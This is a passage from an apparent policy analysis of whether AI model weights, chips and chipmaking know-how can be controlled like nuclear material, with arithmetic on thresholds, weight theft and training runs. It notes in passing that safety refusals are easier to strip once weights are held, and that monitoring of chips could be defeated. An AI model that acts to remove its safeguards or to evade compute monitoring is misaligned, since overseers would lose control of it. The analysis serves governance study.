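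The department acknowledged that computation is a proxy for performance when the model's architecture stays fixed. But researchers keep improving both architectures and training methods. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and wouldn't need a licence to export it. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but because chips are also getting cheaper, each cut would bring more companies under the rule, most of them with harmless products.

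The difficulty became clear within a week of the rule's publication that January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model. DeepSeek reported results in mathematics and coding close to those of OpenAI's best public reasoning model. By the estimate given earlier, training R1 took only one twenty-fifth of the computation set as the American threshold.

A training threshold also ignores computation done after training, though a company can often get better answers from the same weights by letting the model work longer on each question. It misses small specialized systems too, since the software that found 40,000 toxins used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, addressed this gap by requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for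 general models. Such a lower threshold helps only in fields that regulators have already identified as dangerous.

### A threshold of tested ability

A capability test measures more directly what regulators care about. Evaluators give the finished model tasks, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and the rule covers any model that scores above a set level.

The score, though, depends partly on the testers' skill. Later users may get much more out of the same weights by connecting the model to software tools, giving it more time or training it further. A model that is below the limit when its owner sells it may be above it two years later, when the buyer already has the weights. Evaluators would also have to test a version without safeguards, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and, as the Bureau of Industry and Security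 observes, having the weights makes those refusals easier to remove.

Tests also can't be run until the model exists, at least in part, and by then a thief can copy it. Once the best models score close to full marks, a test no longer separates them, and published questions end up in training data. Somebody would have to keep writing new tests, and the parties would have to agree on them, including parties whose own companies would fail them.

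A treaty could require evaluators to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and apply the transfer rule only to models that the tests show to be dangerous. This would spare most developers the cost of testing, but it would still miss a dangerous model trained with little computation.

### Is AI too general for non-proliferation?

Some critics think a ban on transfer would be a mistake even with better thresholds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should not try to restrict who has powerful AI. They say harm depends on how people use a model, which is often not clear from the request, since a marketing department and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email. They also argue that the knowledge to build capable models is already widespread and the cost is falling,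 so keeping models scarce would take an implausible degree of enforcement. And if a few companies hold all the strongest systems, they say, a failure at one of them affects everyone. They favour resilience instead, meaning better defences where attacks land, such as email filters and software security.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who are more favourable to non-proliferation, share part of this worry. They note that only specialists handle the ingredients of a nuclear weapon, while billions of people will use AI on ordinary devices. Software also resembles speech, so restricting it could raise constitutional objections in the United States and similar objections elsewhere.

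The usual reply is that a rule need cover only the most capable systems. The American export control of 2025 took this approach, and the government said it would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. Millions of people might use spreadsheets and translation programs built on AI without handling the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On this view, AI's breadth need not prevent such a rule, just as the breadth of chemistry has not stopped governments from controlling nerve agents.

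The reply is fair, but which models count as "the most capable" keeps changing. If a rule's threshold stays fixed, the rule covers more developers every year and starts to look like the general licensing system that Narayanan and Kapoor object to. If the threshold rises with the state of the art, officials release models they once thought too dangerous to export. The right choice depends on the rule's purpose. A government that wants to keep a military lead over a rival cares about relative ability, so a rising threshold suits it. But if the fear is that a certain level of ability lets a small group make a pathogen, that level stays dangerous after every company has reached it. A rising threshold would then only delay the harm, though the delay could be useful if governments used it to put in place the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

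### Selling weights, or storing them abroad

In the simplest case, a company sends its weights to a buyer in a non-participating state. "Transfer" plainly covers this, even though the seller keeps a copy. The clause should also cover altered copies, since a buyer could otherwise receive a compressed or slightly retrained version and call it a different system. The American control covered weights that had been fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) or quantized (stored less precisely to save space).

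The question is harder when a company puts its model's weights on its own servers in a foreign country. The company hasn't given the weights to anyone, but a foreign government could now seize them. It is arguable whether this counts as a transfer before control passes, as it is with American bombs stationed in Europe. For AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the stricter position and treated the move itself as an export, because even shipments to close allies raise the risk of theft.

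### Theft

A single successful theft matters more for AI than for most controlled goods, because the thief can copy the weights again at almost no cost. Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

At 10 gigabits a second, a speed data centres easily provide, copying the model takes a little over 13 minutes at one byte per parameter and about 27 minutes at two.

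The owner can slow such a theft by limiting all outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights. By the same calculation, a limit of 10 megabits a second would make the theft take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice it. Customers' answers are short pieces of text and need far less capacity than the weights. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. They do little against an insider who can carry a drive out of the building.

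RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights and defines five levels of security. The top level is meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach it, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Until companies reach that level, a transfer ban would keep weights from customers and less capable criminals, but perhaps not from a major power's intelligence service.

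Theft may not breach the ban on transfer, because a company whose model is stolen hasn't transferred it, and a thief working for a non-participating state isn't bound by the ban. The ban on assistance doesn't cover theft either, unless carelessness counts as assisting. Nuclear law deals with theft mainly outside the NPT, through the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which requires states to guard the material in transport and, under an amendment in force since 2016, in storage and use. An AI agreement would need a similar duty to protect. Inspectors would have a harder job, though, because copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing is missing from the stock as it would be after a theft of plutonium.

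Model weights can leak even when they are shared only with trusted recipients. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

### Open release

A developer that publishes its model's weights makes them available to everyone without sending them to any particular recipient. The words "directly or indirectly" in limb (a) arguably cover this, since people in every non-participating state can download the file. But the nuclear suppliers exempt public information, and American export law treats published technology in much the same way. If an AI treaty copied that exemption unchanged, a company could lawfully give its weights to the whole world but could not sell them to one foreign customer. Drafters would have to specify in the text how the treaty treats open release.

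There are good reasons to let developers release open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that they let small research groups study the safety of models, and that small companies had built many of the leading translation programs on them. Industry has also lobbied hard to keep open release legal. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes a 2026 letter from 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, that asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The number of signatories roughly doubled within a day, and those who added their names included OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed.

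The case against is that nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company can withdraw or patch a service.

The effect of a ban on selling closed weights therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the lag at about a year in late 2024. In October 2025, using a broader index of ability, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the estimates don't prove that the gap shrank by that much. In autumn 2026 the best open models still trailed the best closed ones. Roughly speaking, a non-participating state that is denied closed weights has to wait out the lag and then gets similar abilities free.

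Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. A non-transfer agreement among the United States and its allies would not bind those companies, and an American ban on open release would mainly change whose models the rest of the world downloads. If China joined, as it would under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the parties could prevent the open release of future models.

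### Paid access

The word "transfer" fits API access badly because the customer never receives the model's weights. Similarly, the US government advised for years that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. Its reason, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that the provider ships and transmits nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for some rented chips. The earlier reasoning still gives some support for not treating a model's answers as exports, although the answers do cross the border.

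"Assist" fits better. The nuclear guidelines count instruction and consulting as technical assistance, and a model that guides an engineer through a problem provides something close to both. If the engineer is building a covered AI system in a non-participating state, a broad reading of limb (c) would make the model's owner responsible. An owner with millions of customers can't check each one's purpose, so the drafters might limit the duty to cases where the owner knew about the project or had been warned of it, and require owners to verify their large customers' identities.

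Banning all access would remove the main thing that a non-transfer regime can offer outsiders. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an argument for having everyone use advanced AI through an API, which would keep the weights from rivals and criminals. They add that governments would have to set this up before the technology spreads.

### Distillation

Customers with paid access can also copy part of a model's ability without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar answers. The student gains some of the teacher's skill in the areas the questions covered.

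The quantities are small. Ten million answers of a thousand tokens each make ten billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the earlier training example. Training a student with 70 billion weights on them takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is negligible beside a threshold of 10²⁶. The developer still needs a good model to start from, and the chips to run it, so distillation helps a competitor that is already close much more than a beginner.

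OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that Chinese developers had collected answers from the two companies' models on a large scale and trained on them. They said this breached their terms of service and was often done through accounts that hid the developers' identities. Both companies compete with those developers and have an interest in stricter rules. They can see traffic on their own systems, but not how much of a rival's progress came from these answers, and no outsider has measured that either.

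Each answer is sold lawfully, and the student's weights are new numbers that the teacher's owner has never seen. "Transfer" would cover distillation only if the treaty defined it to include passing on abilities. That would be very hard to prove, because models trained on similar public text resemble each other anyway. The phrase "in any way to assist" is broad enough to cover an owner that knowingly sold answers for this purpose, but in the cases the laboratories describe, the owner is the victim. Here too, the useful duty is prevention, with companies checking large customers, watching for patterns of bulk collection and warning each other.

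### Staff who know the method

A researcher who changes employers can carry valuable training methods in her head. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the lead of closed models partly to unpublished advances in algorithms, which let their developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. But it also thought that basic architectures and supporting code were often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, and that nobody could use them to train an advanced model without thousands of chips.

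Limb (a) doesn't apply because no system has changed hands, but limb (c) does because it covers working knowledge. A government could enforce it inside companies with rules like Part 810's for foreign employees. But published research would stay exempt, and AI researchers publish a great deal, so the rule would protect only what companies already keep secret.

### Control 4E091

The United States was the first country to put model weights under export control, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The control, entry 4E091 on the Commerce Department's list, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide limits on chips. The department published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

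The entry covered the weights of closed models trained on 10²⁶ operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. Exporting them to any country required a licence. Officials would presume approval for eighteen partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and presume denial everywhere else. Companies based in the United States or the partner countries could store weights in most other places without a licence if they met set security standards. An American company could therefore have run its model on its own servers in Brazil, but a Brazilian or Polish company that asked for a copy could have expected a refusal, because neither country was among the eighteen.

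The department also claimed authority over weights trained abroad if the training used chips subject to American rules. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) concluded that few closed models above the threshold would fall outside that authority. The law firm doubted that the government could enforce the claim overseas, or that foreign developers would hear of it.

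Set against the routes above, the control was narrow:

| Route | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Sale or storage abroad | Licence required, with the exception for companies based in the US and partner countries |
| Theft | Security conditions for weights stored abroad under the exception; no standard for weights kept at home |
| Open release | Exempt |
| Paid access | No new restriction |
| Distillation | No specific provision; the student's weights covered only if its own training passed 10²⁶ |
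| Staff | Weights listed, training methods not; foreign employees of US and partner-country companies could see the weights without a licence |
| Training a model for a foreign-owned customer | Warning that the cloud provider could be aiding and abetting an illegal export |

The exemption for open weights also covered closed models weaker than the best open one, because the department reasoned that nobody would bother to steal them. Every strong open release, including one from China, could therefore have lifted American controls on closed models of similar ability. The department had justified its threshold by saying that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier, so by exempting some of these models it accepted a limit on what controls can achieve.

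The exemption was also awkwardly drafted. According to the explanation, it was for less *powerful* models, but under the legal note, power was measured in operations, and a model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. Suppose someone using efficient methods could match the best open model with 10²⁵ operations. A company that had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a worse model inefficiently would still, on a literal reading, have needed a licence.

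None of this was tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted at the time that the rule was still in the regulations because the government had not yet published a formal repeal.

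That took another eighteen months, until a new rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule removed 4E091, along with the claim over weights trained abroad and the country tiers (National Law Review, 2026). It said the old framework "has never been enforced", in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The history of 4E091 therefore shows that a government can define controlled weights in law, but it provides no evidence on whether licensing would have kept them from anyone.

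The new rule has no entry for model weights. The government has stopped licensing their transfer and now looks at who benefits from exported chips, which still affects some supply of models. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter may need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it has reason to know that one of the centre's customers trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

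## Can AI chips and chipmaking machines be controlled like nuclear material?

Unlike model weights, AI chips are physical goods that a thief cannot copy. Under limb (b) of the illustrative clause, members could therefore sell them to outsiders only under safeguards, much as Article III(2) of the NPT requires for nuclear material. Few plants can enrich uranium, and inspectors can track what they produce. AI chips come from even fewer suppliers and are easier to count, but nobody can tell by examining a chip what its owner has used it for.

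### Who makes the chips

A state that can't buy enriched uranium can mine ore, which is common, and build its own centrifuges to enrich it. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran did so. But no country, including the United States, makes leading AI chips without foreign machines or parts.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | China's own supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | About 81%; estimates run from 70% to 86% | Huawei, Cambricon and others, selling mostly at home |
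| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | About 90% | Advanced chips made without EUV, too few for home demand |
| EUV machines | ASML | All commercial sales | None on sale, though Chinese teams are trying to copy them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all; SK Hynix sold over half in 2025 | No maker producing in volume |

The Nvidia figure is an estimate for 2026 by the research firm IDC, reported in SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*. The range is wide because analysts disagree about whether to count revenue or units, and about which chips qualify. The TSMC figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who add that most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run.

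Chinese companies have quickly gained ground in China's AI chip market. In 2025 Nvidia still supplied 55% of the AI accelerator cards shipped there, about 2.2 million out of 4 million, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, about half of them made by Huawei. By June 2026 Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, has since claimed that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He also conceded that they are slower than imported chips and that Huawei can't make enough for its Chinese customers.

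Chinese suppliers can hold a large share of a market that foreign suppliers have mostly left and still make too few chips. Memory is one constraint on production. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in November that no Chinese company yet made high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping some under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had reportedly begun trial production of a recent type.

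For now, a supply agreement among the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could limit China's computing power but not eliminate it. The agreement would also restrict third countries less once Huawei had chips to spare. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by making China a founding member.

### Counting chips and finding them

A nuclear plant handles uranium as gas, powder and liquid, so its accounts always contain some measurement error. Chips, by contrast, come in whole units, many with serial numbers, so a treaty body could in principle list every one.

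No register of the world's AI chips exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, each equal in computing power to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch based this estimate on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Under the draft agreement, each party would instead register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't remove chips from the register just by reporting them as scrap.

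Finding undeclared chips is harder than counting them. IAEA inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and detect particles of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped. Chips leave no such residue, so a search depends on evidence from buildings, electricity use, purchase records and informants. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

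Large groups of AI chips are easier to detect than small ones, largely because they use more electricity. The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), or roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts, which requires a substantial grid connection, while 750 draw about half a megawatt, as a large office building might. A centrifuge plant also uses little power and can be hard to spot from the air, so uranium's advantage over chips in ease of detection is smaller than it first appears.

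### Civilian demand and working life

Most uranium in civilian use can't fuel a bomb without further enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, power reactors typically use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. Suppliers can therefore sell reactor fuel knowing that the buyer would need an enrichment plant to turn it into weapon material. AI chips have no equivalent of low enrichment. A company can use the same unmodified processors to run a shopping assistant or to train the world's most capable model.

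Civilian buyers also own far more of the controlled good. Five large technology companies held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Inspectors could therefore cover most of the world's chips by dealing with five owners. But the other 29% is still more than 4 million H100-equivalents, out of a stock of 15 million.

Chip controls have an advantage over nuclear controls because AI chips wear out and become outdated. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so material that escapes control stays dangerous for as long as anyone keeps it. AI chips last only a few years, and newer models outclass them before they fail, so if a country loses its supplier, its stock becomes less useful over time. Controls on chipmaking machines lack this advantage because factories can run the machines for decades.

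### Checking what a chip is doing

Nuclear safeguards track material through a plant. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, and its inspectors compare their measurements with the operator's declarations. Missing uranium is evidence of a breach. Counting chips alone would not reveal the misuse of a data centre, because the same chips could answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next without leaving their racks.

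Under Article VII of the draft agreement, inspectors would therefore continuously monitor how owners use their chips. They would watch power use, heat and network traffic, and could rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does, so slow cables between them would let an owner run an existing model but not train a large new one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

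Most of this would need people on site at first. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner defeat remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that reliable controls inside the chips would take two to five years to develop, and longer to install. They also find that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing model is doing dangerous work. As models become more capable, checking what existing models do matters more, and the analogy with nuclear safeguards becomes weaker.

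If these controls worked, the Executive Council could disable chips from a distance, even stolen ones, which is impossible with uranium. But a government that depends on its data centres might refuse to buy chips that Washington and Beijing could jointly turn off.

### How US law defines a controlled chip

American officials do not inspect workloads in this way. They start with a chip's speed, and the measure they use, total processing performance (TPP), comes from the manufacturer's published figures:

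TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives about the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed for a different format.

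The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both their speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and sold them legally in China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection limit with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres.

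The strictest category now covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. The density test stops designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one fast chip into several small ones. A second category covers some slower chips. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is covered even if it is sold for gaming, and Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2023 exceeded that threshold.

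Processing speed is still an incomplete measure. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and fell just outside both categories, but it had more and faster memory than the H100. How fast a chip runs a model depends heavily on how quickly it can read the weights from memory, so the H20 was well suited to that work. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China.

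The United States then loosened its policy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits cover Nvidia's H200, which is better than the H100 and which officials would previously have been expected to refuse. The volume of a chip that a seller ships to China may not exceed 50% of the volume it sells to American customers. Even so, ServerNews reports that H200 sales there brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026, partly because Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

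Nuclear officials have for decades used 20% as the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. The limits for chips have changed several times in four years, because chip designers worked around some of them and a new administration preferred different ones.

### Memory and machines

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The threshold is again based on density, and memory needs a licence for China if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. All high-bandwidth memory in production at the time exceeded that limit. Without this control, a Chinese company that could make its own processors could have bought the memory abroad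 and packaged the two together at home.

Chipmaking machines correspond to centrifuges rather than uranium. The most important are lithography machines, which governments define partly by how accurately they align one layer of a chip with the next. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for the company's better immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, and it added two older models a year later. Immersion machines matter because a factory can use them to expose the same layer several times, printing finer patterns than one exposure allows. China's leading foundry, SMIC, made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei this way, at higher cost and with more defects than with EUV.

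Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list in July 2023, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing and etching material, and inspecting masks. The American list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers much of the same equipment. The three countries had to align their lists because each dominates different steps of chipmaking. If the United States alone had refused to sell etching machines, a Chinese factory could have bought them from Japan.

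The United States also claims authority over chipmaking machines made in other countries. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the 2024 rule covers foreign equipment that contains even one American-designed or American-made circuit, and exporters must presume that all chipmaking equipment does. One group of machines needs a licence for sale anywhere in China, while most others need one only for sale to listed factories. The rule exempts exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies, but not from South Korea. An agreement among suppliers would make such claims unnecessary, but each government would have to accept the same list.

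### Servicing and spare parts

Unlike enriched uranium, a lithography machine needs continuing support from its supplier. Its lasers, sensors and optical parts wear out, its software needs updates, and engineers have to keep it aligned to within a few nanometres. Factories usually depend on the manufacturer for much of this work, often with its staff on site. An exporting government can therefore still affect a machine years after the sale by requiring licences for parts, software updates and service visits.

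In October 2022, the United States used this power to require Americans to get a licence before supporting Chinese factories that made advanced chips, wherever the equipment came from. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some of those factories. The 2023 revision eased the rule for Americans who work for companies from closely allied countries, so whether a Dutch company's engineers can visit these factories depends largely on Dutch law.

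An engineer who services a machine can also see how heavily the factory uses it and perhaps which products it makes. If the seller stops servicing the machines, its government loses this information, and the factory has a reason to train its own technicians, stockpile parts and take components from spare machines. Nobody outside these companies knows how long an advanced factory could continue that way. A permanent ban on service is therefore probably less useful than the threat of one, particularly if the buyer's government has accepted inspections and wants supplies to continue.

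The same pressure works less well on the chips themselves. A data centre can replace a failed processor from its own stock, and old software will keep running. Suppliers of nuclear technology also get their leverage from equipment, and Iran reduced that leverage by learning to make its own centrifuges.

### Renting chips in another country

American controls already covered Chinese companies' purchases outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (June 2026) explains that a licence is needed for any destination outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy the chips there without a licence, but it could rent time on chips that a Malaysian data centre had bought. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a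 New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers as demand shifted out of China. Smuggling probably also explains some of those imports.

The rule of November 2026 addresses the rental business. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Covered companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the centre exceeds the limit. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must presume that it exceeds the limit unless the exporter can resolve the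 doubt.

Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 700 chips have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million, so this part of the rule requires no licence. If the operator later rents the same developer another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million, which is above the limit, and the operator needs an American licence even though the chips stay in Norway. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Officials decide licence applications case by case.

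This is the closest American law comes to safeguards, because the condition still applies after delivery. The exporter and the data centre check who the customer is, but nobody checks what the customer computes, except under the exemption for recommender systems. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), this exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

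Developers may also be able to avoid the limit. It applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which include sites joined only by a digital connection. A developer might rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unrelated operators and combine them in one training run. The sites would then arguably be linked, but each operator might not know about the others. The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported.

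The legal basis is open to challenge too. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers over rented computing. It now says a 2023 export rule already prohibited rentals in which a covered company was a data centre's main user. Companies that relied on its earlier advice have good reason to dispute that.

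### Why 750 chips can be too few for one rule and too many for another

The American limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 Nvidia H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, by National Law Review's calculation. That is about 47 times the threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,184 TPP.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working backwards from training. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring above 10²². They assume that chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so for 16 of them

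16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

With 750 chips the same run takes 16/750 of the time, or about 16 days.

| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring starts | 7 days | 4 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ban | 2 years | 16 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 8 years | 2 months |
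| 10²⁶ FLOP, the former US threshold for model weights | 200 years | 4 years |

The American limit suits a government that wants to stop a rival from renting enough chips to train the largest models but let ordinary cloud business continue. At one site just under the limit, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than four years. But in about two weeks the same customer could legally complete a run that the draft agreement prohibits, and could repeat it more than twenty times a year. If drafters borrowed the 12 million figure because companies already comply with it, they would defeat the treaty's purpose.

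If the American licence requirement started at the draft's limit of sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers, exporters would have to investigate customers who rent equipment worth about $500,000, many of them universities and small companies. The draft can set its limit so low because exceeding it only brings the chips under monitoring, whereas exceeding the American limit can block a sale.

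Both numbers will soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about three and a half years 16 chips could train a model that requires 750 chips today. The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the cluster limit immediately for thirty days if waiting would create a security risk. Keeping the lower limit after that requires the Executive Council's approval.

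## Can knowledge of how to make chips be kept from spreading?

Controls on chips and chipmaking machines work only while most countries can't make their own. Limb (c) of the illustrative clause protects that position by forbidding parties to help a non-party design or make AI chips. How well such a rule would work depends partly on how much of the knowledge people can write down, because they can send a file abroad in seconds, while a non-party that needs a skilled team has to hire or train one.

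### Recipes, machines and yield

Chip factories follow a recipe at each step. The recipe for plasma etching, for example, sets the gases, pressure, temperature, electrical power and time. An advanced process has more than a thousand steps, and they depend on one another. If one machine deposits a film slightly too thick, the next etch has to run longer. All the recipes fit in a computer file, which could save a competitor years of experiments.

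The competitor still couldn't run a factory from the file alone. Two machines of the same model never behave identically, and each one drifts as its parts wear and residue builds up on its walls, so engineers retune them constantly. Even the owners of a process can't always tell which details matter. Intel dealt with this through a policy called Copy Exactly, duplicating a successful factory down to features that had no known effect on the chips.

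The hardest skill to copy is probably yield learning, the work of raising the share of chips on each wafer that function. If defects fall at random, a common approximation is

yield ≈ e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula penalizes large chips heavily, and AI processors are among the largest made.

| | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
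|---|---|---|
| Phone-sized chip, 1 cm² | 90% | 61% |
| AI processor, 8 cm² | 45% | 2% |

Designers build spare circuits into chips to reduce the effect of defects. A new manufacturing process still produces many defects at first, and engineers have to trace each kind back to one of a thousand steps. People who have done this before recognize patterns that would take a newcomer months to find.

### The case from nuclear weapons

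Much of the skill of making chips is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice rather than from documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses historical records and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design also depends on such knowledge. It concludes that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, because anyone who wanted them back would partly have to invent them again.

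Some of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. The two sociologists recounted in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The United States' later trouble making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, supports the argument. It last made Fogbank in the 1980s, and when it needed more in the 2000s, few records of the process remained and most of the people who knew it had left. The government spent years learning to make the material again.

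But the Manhattan Project shows only how hard the work was for the first people to do it. People in a later programme know that a bomb can be built, and they have better tools. The gas centrifuge is a good test of how much these advantages help.

### Centrifuges, with and without A. Q. Khan

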